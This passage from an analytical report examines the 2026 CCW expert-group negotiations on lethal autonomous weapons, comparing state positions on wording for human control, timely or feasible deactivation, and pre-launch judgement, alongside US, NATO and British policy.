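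In August the Chair suggested three main changes to the clause:

- He reversed "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment".
- He dropped the sentence about constant direct control.
- He added that human beings exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determine from the attack's anticipated effects that the use will comply with IHL.

The Chair called this a "package deal". Delegations that disliked dropping "human" before "control" would get a sentence confirming that humans exercise control, and a condition that somebody has made a legal determination. He deliberately avoided the words "must" and "should".

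Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition to search a valley for 40 minutes. Under the Chair's version, the commander would have to determine before launch that the attack's likely effects were lawful. The clause itself would not require anyone to be able to communicate with the munition after launch.

### The order of "control" and "judgement"

In "human judgment and control", the word "human" can apply to both nouns or only to "judgment". "Control and human judgment" does not specify who or what exercises control.

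Israel welcomed the change because of the timing the old phrase implied. Its delegate argued that afternoon that presenting human judgement and control as a single concept "strongly invites" people to think of ongoing human control over the system's operation, although other readings were possible (United Nations, 2026). Israel wanted room for judgement that people exercise before launch.

The United States pointed out that the GGE had never agreed on the term "human control". It added that militaries had built automated controls into weapons for decades, and that these carried out human judgements about what the law requires. Britain thought that human-operated controls were only part of what compliance might require. For instance, a boundary programmed into a drone restrains it during flight without anyone operating the boundary.

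Pakistan answered that people are behind every such measure, because they draw the boundary, limit the duration, choose the targets and keep the ability to switch the weapon off. It argued that leaving "human" out of the text invites the idea that a machine could control itself. Egypt worried that militaries would consider a system compliant because of its technical controls alone and treat human judgement as an afterthought. Sri Lanka wanted the clause to begin with human judgement because criminal liability for war crimes depends on what a person intended and knew.

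China also preferred the old order, but for a different reason. It regarded judgement as part of human control and wanted human control to be the core of the clause. It also wanted to keep the sentence ruling out constant control. This is consistent with its 2022 working paper, which asked for a constant ability to suspend a weapon.

The word order probably mattered less than the amount of debate suggests. The Chair's next sentence attributed control to human beings, and Portugal acknowledged that this already captured its point, though it disliked the reversal. Neither order specifies a time, and the July draft had explicitly ruled out the reading that troubled Israel. Germany preferred the old order but cared more about the paragraphs' overall content. Mexico would accept the new order if the GGE also adopted Ireland's proposal, and Belgium took a similar position. These governments were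 willing to trade the word order for stronger wording on what people must be able to do.

### Why both sides disliked the Chair's condition

The United States, Israel and Russia objected, for different reasons, to the condition that people "determine" the attack's legality. The United States agreed that the rules on attack require people to make certain judgements in good faith, but it did not think the law requires a specific determination of legal compliance, or that one is always practically possible. Israel found the condition hard to reconcile with indirect control. Russia asked who would decide whether a commander had forecast the consequences correctly, and proposed deleting the condition.

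Other delegations thought it demanded too little. New Zealand feared that a state could satisfy the clause simply by finding the use legal, a concern the ICRC shared. To connect the finding with what happens next, New Zealand proposed that people determine that the use "will be carried out in compliance" with IHL. Switzerland said that people must also implement the necessary technical and operational measures. Austria went further and could not accept any wording implying that a single advance authorization was enough.

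Both complaints can be correct, because they concern different parts of the Chair's condition. The United States thought that requiring a formal legal determination went beyond the law, while Austria objected that the determination was required only once. Changing "determine" to a softer verb would have helped only with the American complaint. The Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, speaking also for Utrecht University, suggested "assess" because it covers the process of legal reasoning as well as its result.

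### Ireland's proposal

Ireland had already suggested its alternative in informal consultations, and its delegate presented it to the formal meeting on the morning of 1 September.

Ireland accepted the Chair's reversed word order and the phrase "directly or indirectly". It restored the sentence ruling out constant direct control. It then replaced the Chair's condition with two requirements that would apply regardless of how people exercise control:

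- Human beings must retain the judgement necessary to determine that the effects of using the weapon will comply with IHL "in the circumstances of their use".
- They must also keep the capacity to act on that judgement, or "give effect" to it, "throughout the operation of the system".

The delegate described this as "retained capacity" and said that existing state practice already met the standard. The standard was meant to prevent a single determination before activation from replacing human judgement indefinitely. The longer a weapon operates by itself before using force, the less the original judgement means, as the earlier comparison of a shell with a loitering munition illustrates.

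Ireland tied the proposal to other parts of the text. It wanted to restore a limit on the number of engagements, which it considered one of the few concrete restraints on how much a single judgement could cover. It also wanted the list of control measures to be mandatory. Ireland thought that if the GGE both reversed the word order and made the measures illustrative, the text would only restate IHL, whereas the purpose of the CCW was to explain how general rules apply to new weapons.

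More than a dozen delegations spoke favourably about the proposal that day, including Austria, Brazil, Mexico, Panama, Colombia and Denmark. France could support the Chair's text as it stood, but it saw promise in some ideas from the Irish and British proposals. These included having commanders act on their judgement, or "give effect" to it, but did not include the words "throughout the operation".

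The United States used similar language. Its delegate said that human beings need to give effect to their judgements through control, directly or indirectly, and that this could include measures taken before the weapon's use. Pakistan noticed the overlap and suggested that the two sides were closer than they seemed. By the end of the day, delegations with very different aims had accepted some version of the link between judgement and control. The remaining dispute was narrower and concerned how long people must be able to act and what they must be able to do.

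### Singapore, Finland and Israel object

Singapore argued that Ireland's phrase seemed to require constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy and be impossible in practice, for instance in air defence.

The conceptual part of this argument is weak. A ship's gun in automatic mode meets the GGE's definition of an autonomous weapon even though the crew can switch it off. The gun would lose its autonomy only if the crew had to intervene, rather than merely being able to.

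The air defence example is harder to answer because "capacity" could mean just a working switch, or also enough time to think about each incoming missile. Ireland said existing practice already met its standard, which makes sense only if a working switch is enough, since missile defence crews often cannot consider each target. But Ireland did not write that meaning into the text, so Singapore had reason to ask for clearer wording.

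Finland thought the phrase could require an operator to be able to intervene at any point in the operation, which is impossible after a weapon's point of no return. It also argued that an autonomous weapon's onboard intelligence can abort an attack at any point in the authorized operation. Software may therefore be able to stop an attack when a person no longer can. This is a good argument for building such software, but whether the software would satisfy Ireland's clause depends on what "that judgment" refers to.

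Suppose engineers and commanders decide that a munition must never strike a bus, and program it to break off if its camera recognizes one. The software applies their judgment for the whole flight, even with no radio link. If "that judgment" means the one people made before launch, this may be enough, because Ireland allowed indirect control. But if soldiers beside the target begin to surrender in a way that nobody programmed the munition to recognize, someone has to make a new judgment, which the software can carry out only if that person can communicate with the munition.

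Ireland's explanation suggests that humans must make new judgements after activation, because Ireland did not want a single decision beforehand to be enough. The Czech Republic, which supported indirect control and opposed a mandatory checklist, took a related position. It accepted that technical systems may recognize and classify objects, but said that humans must make the legal assessment. Under that principle, software can enforce a human decision but cannot make the decision if no human has.

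Germany liked most of Ireland's wording and found it simpler than the Chair's condition. It suggested only one change, ending the sentence after "give effect to that judgment", because the rest could imply constant direct control or oversight, which would contradict the previous sentence. Finland favoured the same cut. The two sentences are consistent if "capacity" means an ability that people need not use, but a reader might still see a contradiction.

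The cut would also remove the clearest sign that the requirement continues after launch. A government defending a weapon that nobody can recall could then argue that a commander who can decide not to launch it has, in a sense, the capacity to give effect to a judgement. Ireland could reply that people cannot "retain" a capacity that ends at launch, but the government's argument would still be plausible. South Korea said it needed more time to understand what retention meant.

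Israel had "serious concerns" about Ireland's language and proposed a shorter condition, under which human beings exercise control directly or indirectly "provided that the use" of the weapon will comply with IHL. It wanted the clause to focus on the legal outcome and leave states to choose how to reach it, which would avoid prescribing when anyone must make a decision. But outcomes are hard to separate from judgements in the law of attack, because whether an attack is proportionate depends on the civilian harm and military advantage that the attackers expect. Somebody therefore has to form an expectation before the clause can apply. Israel's version would leave open whether anyone must revise that expectation during the attack.

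### Norway and Pakistan reply

Norway answered Singapore with the interpretation described earlier, that people must be able to apply a judgement to the weapon whenever the law requires one but need not control it constantly. Norway based this on the duty of constant care in Article 57.

On Norway's reading, the requirement depends on where the weapon is and what it can do. Nobody knows in advance when a bus will arrive beside a target, so a commander needs a working link whenever civilians *might* appear and the munition could still harm them. This could be almost the whole flight over a town, which would make the reading nearly as strict as an absolute rule. A commander may hardly ever need the link over empty sea.

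Norway's reading gives sensible results for the earlier examples. It would permit the munition that loses its link for 20 minutes but cannot strike until the link returns, because people can still act on a new judgement before anyone is in danger. It would normally rule out a munition that searches a busy town for 40 minutes after its crew can no longer stop it. Both munitions would fail a literal rule that people must be able to intervene throughout the operation.

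Norway's own amendment did not quite express this. It kept the requirement for a capacity that lasts throughout the operation, then added "including where reassessment is required by changing circumstances". The word "including" does not limit the requirement to those circumstances, so a military lawyer who had not heard Norway's speech could read the clause as an absolute rule. Wording such as "whenever the law requires a new judgement" would have expressed Norway's position more exactly, and might have answered some of Singapore's concerns.

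Norway also wanted people to "make" the necessary judgements, rather than "retain" the necessary judgement, as Ireland had wanted. This is stricter, because a commander might retain the ability to judge an attack without ever using it. Norway added that people may exercise control at different stages of the weapon's life cycle, which was a concession to supporters of indirect control.

Pakistan supported Ireland's proposal and was happy to consider Norway's. Its main contribution was to ask what "giving effect" to a judgement requires and answer with its distinction between care, which is a matter of conduct, and capacity.

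Suppose a commander spends two hours studying the valley, sets cautious limits on the search, and launches a munition that has no radio receiver. However careful the commander was, nobody can protect the passengers when the bus arrives. If compliance with a treaty depended only on the commander's conduct before launch, militaries would have less reason to buy weapons that people can stop.

Pakistan's distinction shows that taking care cannot replace the ability to intervene. It does not show that the law already requires this ability in every attack, since gunners cannot recall a shell. Supporters of the Irish text would need to derive such a requirement from existing law, and the duty to cancel an attack has the limits discussed earlier. They could instead propose the ability to intervene as a new safeguard, but Türkiye and the United States objected to anything that appeared to set a new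 legal standard on control.

### Sri Lanka and Cuba ask for more

Sri Lanka's position was stricter than Ireland's. It called the word "indirect" a "critical legal loophole" because the word would let machines carry out attacks without active real-time supervision and reduce human control to programming before the mission. It said real-time control was necessary for a responsible chain of command and for timely deactivation. It also opposed making control depend on the operational context, arguing that militaries could cite context to lower the standard whenever they wanted.

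Taken literally, this would rule out many of the weapons that other delegations wanted to regulate. No one would have real-time control of a munition while its link was down for 20 minutes, even if it could not strike during that time. But in the same speech, Sri Lanka said it understood the practical aspects of direct and indirect control in real operations, and it welcomed attempts to bridge the gap.

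The objection to "indirectly" is stronger than the demand for real-time control. If people may exercise control directly or indirectly, a government can choose indirect control alone. The Asia-Pacific Institute and Utrecht University noticed a similar problem in proposals referring to measures "before or during" a weapon's use. They pointed out that measures before and during use are not mutually exclusive, and suggested "and/or". That wording would make it clearer that militaries can combine careful limits with an ability to intervene, but it would not require them to do so.

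Cuba proposed adding an "effective capacity for human intervention, correction or deactivation of the system". It seems to have asked for this capacity "at all times", but the speech-recognition software garbled the start of the phrase. If so, Cuba's wording was clearer than Ireland's in that it named the actions people must be able to take.

Even Stop Killer Robots did not ask for constant direct control. It told the GGE that the level of judgement and control should always be "sufficient", but that the measures for achieving it could vary. The ICRC likewise said that people must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but that IHL does not necessarily demand direct control over the weapon itself. Limits on targets and area may achieve this for a missile defence system over open sea, but with a drone over a town, people may also need to be able to call off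 the attack.

### Positions on 1 September

| Delegation | Order of the words | Control after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Would accept "control" first with stronger wording elsewhere | Capacity throughout the operation |
| Norway | Preferred "judgement" first, but flexible | Capacity whenever the law requires a judgement |
| Pakistan | "Judgement" first | Supported Ireland's text and open to Norway's |
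| Sri Lanka | "Judgement" first | Real-time control, but open to compromise |
| China | "Judgement" first | Control need not be constant |
| Bulgaria | Preferred "judgement" first, but flexible | No constant direct control; willing to consider Ireland's text |
| Denmark | Would accept "control" first | Constant direct control not necessarily required; found Ireland's text promising |
| Germany | Preferred "judgement" first, but flexible | Keep the capacity, delete "throughout the operation" |
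| Finland | Accepted the Chair's text | Same deletion if others adopted Ireland's text |
| Singapore | Thought the Chair's edits a step in the right direction | Opposed Ireland's phrase as unworkable |
| Israel | "Control" first | Opposed Ireland's text; measures before use may be enough |
| United States | "Control" first | Control may include measures taken before use |
| Türkiye | No stated preference | Restore the sentence ruling out constant direct control |

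The positions of Denmark and Bulgaria show how much agreement there was despite the competing drafts. Denmark said that IHL has no explicit rule on human judgement and control, but that using an autonomous weapon always requires some human involvement to comply with the law. Bulgaria said that IHL does not require human control at every stage but does require control over a weapon's effects. Both could support the Chair's package and were open to Ireland's.

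Türkiye also wanted to record that human control over the use of force was not an established rule of customary law. It supported such control as policy, but argued that states had not yet developed the consistent practice and sense of legal obligation that a customary rule requires. This helps explain why it accepted "directly or indirectly" but still wanted the sentence on constant control back, since that sentence would make it harder to derive a stricter duty from the clause later.

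### From the informal talks to the adopted text

The Chair closed the session on 1 September by saying that the delegations were "not in a very comfortable position" on these paragraphs. They discussed the clause informally the next evening. On the morning of 3 September, the Chair circulated a revised draft report and said the new version of the clause reflected those talks. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript, many delegations could accept it, but some still had concerns.

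He had also changed the preceding paragraph, on the law governing the weapons' use, to match the CCW's preamble, which refers to international law applicable in armed conflict. He then aligned the control clause with that paragraph. The United States had suggested the preamble's wording as an alternative to a broader reference to international law. Switzerland, Peru and South Korea had been willing to consider it, partly because every CCW party had already agreed to the preamble.

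Delegations gave their first reactions that day. India thought the paragraphs on the human element were "in a good shape", according to the United Nations (2026) transcript of the afternoon. Finland, Denmark and Bulgaria were ready to support the draft as it stood. Ireland considered it a solid basis and thought the group was close to agreement. Pakistan, however, singled out the control clause as needing more work by the GGE, and China still had concerns about the draft but did not specify them. Norway called the draft a "razor-thin landing zone" and warned that it would be hard to support if others weakened it further. The Chair moved the remaining discussion of the clause to another informal meeting that night.

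On 4 September, shortly before the GGE adopted its report, Türkiye stated its understanding that the text created no new legal standards on control and did not require constant direct control (United Nations transcript).

The point about constant control would not have contradicted Ireland's proposal, which also ruled out such control. More importantly, Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I. It accepted the report's "must" clauses only to the extent of its own legal obligations, and did not accept that they reflected settled customary law. Norway's argument for reassessing an attack relied on Article 57 of that protocol, so Türkiye could join the consensus without accepting Norway's reasoning.

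The Chair presented the adopted report to a preparatory meeting the following week. He said it requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict, and specifies how people exercise them, along with related measures (United Nations transcript). Human Rights Watch also reported that the text affirms that legal compliance requires human control and judgement, but criticized the report for narrowing the scope from all international law to IHL alone (Human Rights Watch).

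The Chair's "requirement" is compatible with Türkiye's denial of a new standard if the clause only restates states' existing duties. Governments can still disagree about what those duties include, as Norway and Israel did. None of the three accounts mentions the words "throughout the operation". Human Rights Watch's list of deletions doesn't show whether the words were accepted either, because they came from Ireland's proposal, not the July draft.

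Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, and that the result was well below its expectations. It still considered the common understanding on core elements a considerable achievement and wanted to negotiate a protocol based on the adopted text. The Chair, Türkiye and Human Rights Watch did not describe the control clause as requiring states to ensure that a person can reach every weapon after launch. If the clause does not require this, any such obligation would have to come from existing law or from the report's separate measures on deactivating and limiting weapons.

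## "Timely" deactivation and intervention "to the extent feasible"

Besides the control clause, the GGE drafted a deactivation clause on switching weapons off. In September 2026 delegations disagreed about whether people should be able to stop a weapon "in a timely manner" or only "to the extent feasible". A weapon can meet either standard without meeting the other, although both sound like requests for reasonable effort.

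An intervention is "timely" if it comes soon enough to prevent the harm, regardless of how hard the crew tried. Judging whether people intervened "to the extent feasible" means comparing what they did with what they could practically have done. A CCW protocol on mines defines feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, including military considerations.

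Suppose an army launches a munition that has no radio receiver, and a bus pulls up beside the target. The crew cannot intervene in time because the munition cannot receive a stop command, but the crew has still done everything feasible during the flight, since there was nothing it could do. Now suppose a second crew has a working link and stops its munition with one second to spare. The crew would have seen the bus 20 seconds sooner if someone had switched on another screen in the same room. Its intervention was timely, but the crew did less than was feasible.

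"Feasible" can therefore require more than "timely" of a well-equipped military, and nothing of one that has no means of intervening. How much it excuses depends on when the test applies, which the phrase "to the extent feasible" does not specify. The ICRC would apply it when the commander chooses a weapon, but a critic could apply it earlier, when the defence ministry decided not to pay for a receiver.

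### The deactivation clause from December to September

The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS joined timely deactivation and built-in mechanisms such as self-destruction with "and/or". "Timely" applies only to deactivation, so a state that relies on a built-in mechanism instead doesn't have to make it timely. For example, a munition that destroys itself after an hour would satisfy the clause even if it normally strikes within 15 minutes.

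By 1 September 2026, delegations were describing the clause differently. According to the United Nations transcript, the United Arab Emirates, Sri Lanka and Ecuador referred to deactivating or neutralizing a weapon in a timely manner, and none of them mentioned self-destruction as a separate option. If the Chair had included the built-in mechanisms in "neutralized", "timely" would have applied to them too, and the one-hour timer would no longer have been enough.

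The three governments supported "timely" for different reasons. The United Arab Emirates called timely deactivation an important operational guarantee in case a weapon departs from its task or legal requirements. It also wanted the text to remain flexible, and saw no conflict between the two aims. Ecuador included timely deactivation among the measures that make human control effective, because it thought an evaluation before launch was not enough. Sri Lanka argued that timely deactivation requires real-time control, which is true only if a person must deactivate the weapon. A munition that shuts itself down when it leaves a permitted area may stop in time without anyone watching it.

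China wanted to rewrite the clause. Its delegate pointed out that some small weapons deactivate automatically once they lose their connection, and proposed that developers incorporate "appropriate deactivation and self-destruction capabilities" in them "as needed". This would replace a test of whether the weapon stops in time with a judgement about whether it needs a way to stop at all. A developer might need such a capability because civilians could be near the target, or only to keep the technology from an enemy. China's wording covers both reasons and lets whoever makes the judgement choose between them. It is also much weaker than China's 2022 description of acceptable weapons, which people can suspend "at any time".

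The ICRC opposed weakening any of the measures, partly because they reflect what militaries already do with any weapon, including existing autonomous ones. Switzerland thought the GGE had already cut the practical measures considerably, "perhaps already too much", and asked it to keep the rest. But Canada did not regard the measures as existing or cumulative obligations. On this view, a state could sometimes comply with the law without the deactivation measure, and the choice between "timely" and "feasible" would then matter less.

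The Chair mentioned no changes to the deactivation clause when he went through the main changes in his revised draft of 3 September, according to that morning's United Nations transcript. The United States said the draft was a sufficiently robust basis for further work, but wanted to check that it stated legal principles accurately and did not present anything else as law. This concern could still have affected the clause, because the US delegation did not regard timely deactivation as a legal requirement.

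The clause probably survived in some form. Human Rights Watch had named the ability to deactivate a weapon among its top priorities, and did not mention its removal when criticizing deletions after the adoption. The deletions it criticized did include all references to design and development, so China's proposal, which was about developers, is unlikely to have survived as worded. None of these accounts gives the adopted wording, so it is unclear whether the clause still includes "timely".

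### The American alternatives

The United States objected to "in a timely manner" because, in its delegate's words, IHL "does not abstractly impose time limits" on the operation of weapon systems. According to the United Nations transcript, it offered two measures instead, each to apply only "to the extent feasible":

- Neutralizing or deactivating a weapon "when it no longer serves the military purpose for which it was activated".
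- Acting to "redirect, suspend, or cancel an engagement", or supervising the weapon and stepping in by other means, where the rules on attack make this necessary.

The objection is correct about the general law but does not fit the clause very well. "Timely" does not limit how long a weapon may operate. A munition could fly for two days and still shut down within a second of receiving a stop command. The phrase would set a time limit only if it meant "soon after activation", and nobody in the debate read it that way. The United States had a stronger point when it called the phrase abstract, since the clause doesn't specify what the deactivation must come in time to prevent. The drafters could have fixed this by adding words such as "before it causes unlawful harm".

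The first US measure does specify a reference point, the end of the weapon's military purpose. This works well for mines, where the wording comes from, because a mine can remain dangerous long after the fighting has moved on. It works less well for a weapon during an attack. If a bus pulls up beside an artillery piece, a munition sent to destroy the artillery still serves its military purpose, so the measure would not require anyone to deactivate it.

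The second measure does cover the bus, and in some ways it is better than the December clause, which covered only ending the weapon's operation. The US text also covers redirecting it, so a crew could move the munition to another part of the valley and keep using it. The US delegate said the measure responded to a concern from Ireland and others that a long time might pass between a person's judgement and the weapon's effects. It would also widen the range of possible measures, since India had noted that there could be various ways to abort an attack.

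The US position is close to Norway's on the control clause, because the United States also tied intervention to what the rules on attack make necessary. They differed over a weapon that nobody can reach when the law requires a new judgement. Norway considers that a failure to meet the requirement, but under the US text it may mean only that intervention was not feasible.

#### What the United States thought feasibility could excuse

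The US delegation did not want feasibility to qualify everything. It listed three measures that it considers always necessary under the rules on attack:

1. Militaries use the weapon within a responsible chain of command that applies the rules.
2. People assess the effects they expect the weapon to have.
3. People take measures to limit harm to civilians.

Feasibility affects how well people must do these things, but not whether they must do them. For example, a commander with ten minutes can assess an attack less thoroughly than one with a day, but both have to assess it. By contrast, the delegate said that neutralizing a weapon or intervening in its operation is "at times not feasible" at all.

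Under the US proposal, an army launching a munition without a receiver would still have to expect the attack to be lawful, and it might need to restrict the search to a smaller area because nobody could intervene later. But these substitutes all depend on what people expect before launch, so they may not help the passengers on the bus if nobody expected it to be there.

Feasibility also varies with a military's equipment. Suppose two armies use the same munition in the same hills, but only one has relay drones that would keep the radio link working. Continuous supervision is feasible only for that army, so it has the stricter duty. IHL already accepts this difference for precautions in general, and a rule that ignored it might be impossible for poorer states to follow. But a feasibility standard gives governments a reason not to buy relay drones. A "timely" requirement avoids this incentive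 because the test is the same for both armies.

The wording also fits the broader US approach. In March 2026 the United States had proposed "good faith human judgement and care" as an alternative to "human control", according to a Lieber Institute commentary. Under Pakistan's distinction between care and capacity, good faith and feasibility are matters of care, whereas "timely" depends on whether the weapon stops.

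### Supervised weapons in US policy

US military policy contains a test that closely resembles "timely". Under Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, designers of "operator-supervised" weapons must let operators intervene and end an engagement before damage reaches unacceptable levels, even when the weapon malfunctions. This ties the deadline for intervention to the level of damage, a reference point that the GGE's clause lacked.

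The definition refers to "unacceptable" damage, so operators need not prevent all damage. Suppose a gun fires at small drones over an army's own base and mistakes a survey drone for an attacker. If the crew stops the gun after one mistaken shot, the damage may be acceptable, and the gun still counts as supervised. But a loitering munition strikes only once. If its mistake would kill a busload of people, the operator has to stop it before impact, so the same definition requires much earlier intervention. The directive doesn't specify how much damage is acceptable or who decides.

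The directive treats supervised weapons as one category of autonomous weapon and doesn't require every weapon to be supervised. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), US policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons. The directive requires senior officials to review most of them before development and again before use, but it exempts certain supervised weapons that defend bases and vehicles against sudden attacks. So the ability to stop a weapon in time can make approval easier, but a weapon can be approved without it.

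The directive's general requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a Lieber Institute commentary, Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani interpret this to mean that commanders and operators must remain able to understand, intervene in and override the system when necessary. This seems to overstate the policy, since the directive allows autonomous weapons without operator supervision. They are more convincing on what "appropriate" means, suggesting that a system shooting down drones under heavy attack may need less human input while operating than a loitering munition over a city.

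The department issued the directive in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. In May 2026, Mako and Al-Thani still described it as the foundation of the US approach. The department can change the directive without a new law, but it must notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days and explain why. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, describes a newer duty to notify Congress of waivers within 30 days. The notice must explain the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last.

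Congress might go further. A Senate committee approved draft rules on autonomous weapons in 2026, but it was uncertain whether the full Congress would pass them, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

### NATO and Britain

In its 2021 strategy on artificial intelligence, NATO adopted a principle of "governability", under which users of military AI should be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to take steps such as disengaging or deactivating a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principle has no equivalent of "timely" or "feasible". Taken literally, it requires the ability to intervene even when that is not feasible, but it would not rule out intervening too late.

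Like the European Parliament's 2021 resolution, NATO's text is mainly about systems that go wrong. Its reference to unintended consequences may cover a case where a munition is working as designed but a bus is beside the target. However, it gives disengagement and deactivation as examples of responses to unintended behaviour. The US definition of supervised weapons is broader because it includes malfunctions but isn't limited to them.

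British policy depends even less on intervention. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Such involvement can mean supervising a weapon in real time or setting limits on its operation beforehand. If those limits were adequate for the context, a British commander could comply without any means of stopping the weapon.

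Britain took the same approach in Geneva. On 1 September its delegate warned that focusing on responsibility at a single point in a weapon's life cycle would miss other kinds of governance and control. She wanted the control clause to explain how measures of control give effect to the judgements the law requires, including those about an attack's expected effects. She did not discuss the individual measures, so the speech does not show whether Britain preferred "timely" or "to the extent feasible".

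### A munition that loses its link

One case shows how far these texts differ. A commander sends an autonomous munition to look for artillery in a valley, after properly concluding that the attack would be lawful. Ten minutes before the munition arrives, an enemy jammer cuts its radio link. The munition carries on, searches for five minutes and dives at a gun. Two minutes before the dive, a bus pulls up beside the gun. The crew can see the bus through another drone's camera but cannot contact the munition.

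| Wording | Result if the munition carries on |
|---|---|
| GGE, December 2025 | Fails, unless the munition has a self-destruct mechanism, however slow |
| "Deactivated or neutralized in a timely manner" | Fails |
| US, on neutralizing | Passes, because the artillery is still a military target |
| US, on intervening | Passes if nothing more was feasible |
| China, "as needed" | Passes if the developer reasonably saw no need for a shutdown |
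| US Directive 3000.09 | Not supervised during the gap, but policy may still allow it |
| NATO, 2021 | Probably passes, because the munition behaves as intended |
| Britain, 2022 | Passes if the limits set before launch were adequate |

These results follow from each wording alone. Other rules might still make the attack unlawful, particularly if the commander should have expected traffic in the valley.

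The result under the US intervention measure depends on when the feasibility test applies. The crew could do nothing during the last 15 minutes, but before launch someone could have programmed the munition to disable itself after three minutes without a link. It would then have come down seven minutes short of the valley, possibly over empty ground. If this was practical, a government could hardly argue that cancelling the attack was not feasible, and the US wording would lead to the same result as "timely".

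A military would reply that such a shutdown lets the enemy defeat every munition with a jammer. This is a serious drawback, since the ability to work without a link is one of the main reasons to make a weapon autonomous. If civilians have a 1 in 200 chance of arriving each minute, as assumed earlier, the chance that they arrive in the 15 minutes after the link fails is 1 − 0.995¹⁵, or about 7%. For every 100 munitions that lost their links, an automatic shutdown would prevent about 7 strikes with civilians beside the target, but it would also stop the other 93. In a desert, where the chance might be 1 in 10,000 each minute, it would stop all 100 munitions to prevent an average of 0.15 such strikes.

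The "feasible" standard lets a military weigh this disadvantage, because feasibility includes military considerations. That makes the standard sensible in the desert but dangerous near a town, where a commander who badly wants to destroy the artillery also decides whether a shutdown is practical. A "timely" standard would impose the same requirement in both places, although its main effect over the desert would be the loss of munitions, and it would protect very few people there.

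Instead of carrying on or shutting down, the munition could circle short of the valley until the link returned or its fuel ran out. It could also attack only targets that a person had already selected. Directive 3000.09 has a similar rule for *semi-autonomous* weapons on unmanned vehicles, which may engage only targets an operator has selected and must not choose new ones if they lose communications. In the valley, this rule would stop the munition from switching to another vehicle, but it would not protect a bus beside a gun that the operator had already chosen.

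A clause could combine the two tests by requiring that people be able to stop the weapon in time, and that the weapon refrain from attacking or disable itself if they lose that ability. Drafters could allow an exception if the commander determines before launch that the attack would remain lawful throughout the period and area in which the link might fail, even if the weapon could not be recalled. The desert attack might qualify, but an attack near a busy road probably would not.

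## Control exercised before launch, and limits on how long a weapon may run

A commander who launches a munition that nobody can recall must judge beforehand that any strike it might make would be lawful. Some governments think this is acceptable in many settings besides empty desert. They hold that people can make the decisive judgement before activation, as long as they make it properly and set suitable limits on the weapon.

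### The case for judging an attack in advance

The United States took this view when it preferred "good faith human judgement and care" to "human control". Mako and Al-Thani's Lieber Institute commentary identifies three arguments that recur in US statements:

- IHL already demands human judgement where it matters, in distinction, proportionality and precautions, so no new legal definitions are necessary.
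- Fixed standards of control could put a military at a disadvantage against enemies who ignore them.
- People remain accountable throughout, because commanders set the mission, operators step in when required and lawyers review the weapon before anyone uses it.

The second argument has some force against a rule that operators must supervise a weapon constantly, since an enemy can jam the link. As an argument against limits in general, it would count equally against every rule of IHL, since each restrains a military whose enemy may break it. In Mako and Al-Thani's own example, an American destroyer launches a loitering munition at a suspicious vessel in the Red Sea, and an operator must authorize the engagement. The example cannot show that an early human decision is enough, because it includes a late one.

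The United States suggested that people should weigh the circumstances of an attack in good faith, using the information reasonably available at the time. This standard would protect commanders from being judged in hindsight. A commander who studies a valley carefully and has no reason to expect civilians would meet it, even if a bus arrives an hour later.

The law of attack supports this up to a point. According to the United Nations transcript of 1 September, Britain noted that Article 57 refers to the effects attackers expect and the advantage they anticipate. Singapore wanted to keep the word "anticipated" in the control clause because the legal standard is forward-looking and does not require perfect prediction. Ukraine compared it to the "reasonable military commander" standard from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. But an expectation can become outdated. If a commander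 reasonably expects at noon that an attack will harm nobody, that expectation may no longer justify a strike at six.

According to Israel, people exercise this earlier judgement when they design the system, set its operational parameters, plan the mission and decide to activate it. Suppose an army wants to destroy artillery in a valley. Engineers build software that recognizes guns and ignores buses, a commander restricts the search to the valley for 40 minutes, planners pick an hour with little traffic, and somebody decides to launch. Israel also wanted "measures implemented prior to use" to count among the factors that determine how much control an attack needs. More work beforehand could then justify less supervision after launch.

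One advantage of these early decisions is that a planner with two hours has time to deliberate, unlike a Patriot operator with ten seconds. Their weakness is that different people make them. The engineers know how the software fails but nothing about the valley, while the commander may know the valley but not how the software fails, so possibly nobody has judged the attack as a whole. As a remedy, the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security and Utrecht University proposed requiring those who plan or decide upon an attack to be able to anticipate its effects in the circumstances of the time, taking account of the whole weapon system.

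Control before launch could be difficult for the shifting networks of weapons and sensors that Sari describes in EJIL: Talk!, because a commander might not know in advance which combination will carry out the strike.

### Whether control is a duty or a means

Australia told the GGE that exercising control and human judgement is "not a distinct legal obligation" but a means of complying with IHL. Israel likewise said that judgement and control are not a standalone rule. The treaties support this view to the extent that they contain rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions but no separate article on human control. The ICRC also derives control from existing rules, those that require users to anticipate, direct and limit the effects of their weapons.

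These positions are closer than they sound, because a means of obeying a law can itself be compulsory. A law against selling unsafe food need not mention refrigerators, but a fishmonger can hardly obey it in July without one, though a baker may. Australia thinks the necessary measures depend on the circumstances, while the ICRC thinks every autonomous weapon needs all of the GGE's measures, though their details will vary. Even the United States regards some measures as always necessary, so the disagreement is about which ones are, and particularly whether the ability to intervene is one of them.

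The legal status of human control still matters when nothing goes visibly wrong. Suppose an army launches a munition with no receiver and no limits on its search, and by luck it hits only artillery. If control is a separate duty, the army broke that duty at launch. If control is only a means of complying with other rules, a critic has to show that the launch violated one of those rules, for example because the commander could not have anticipated the effects. The critic may well be right, but would need evidence of what the commander knew, which is in the army's files.

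### How a judgement goes stale

Norway, Ecuador and others replied that an early judgement is not always enough, and Cameroon did not want control treated as merely an act at the moment of launch. Technology has made the problem worse. PAX explains that weapons have become more mobile and their target recognition more complex, so a user may not know exactly where and when an attack will happen or what might trigger it.

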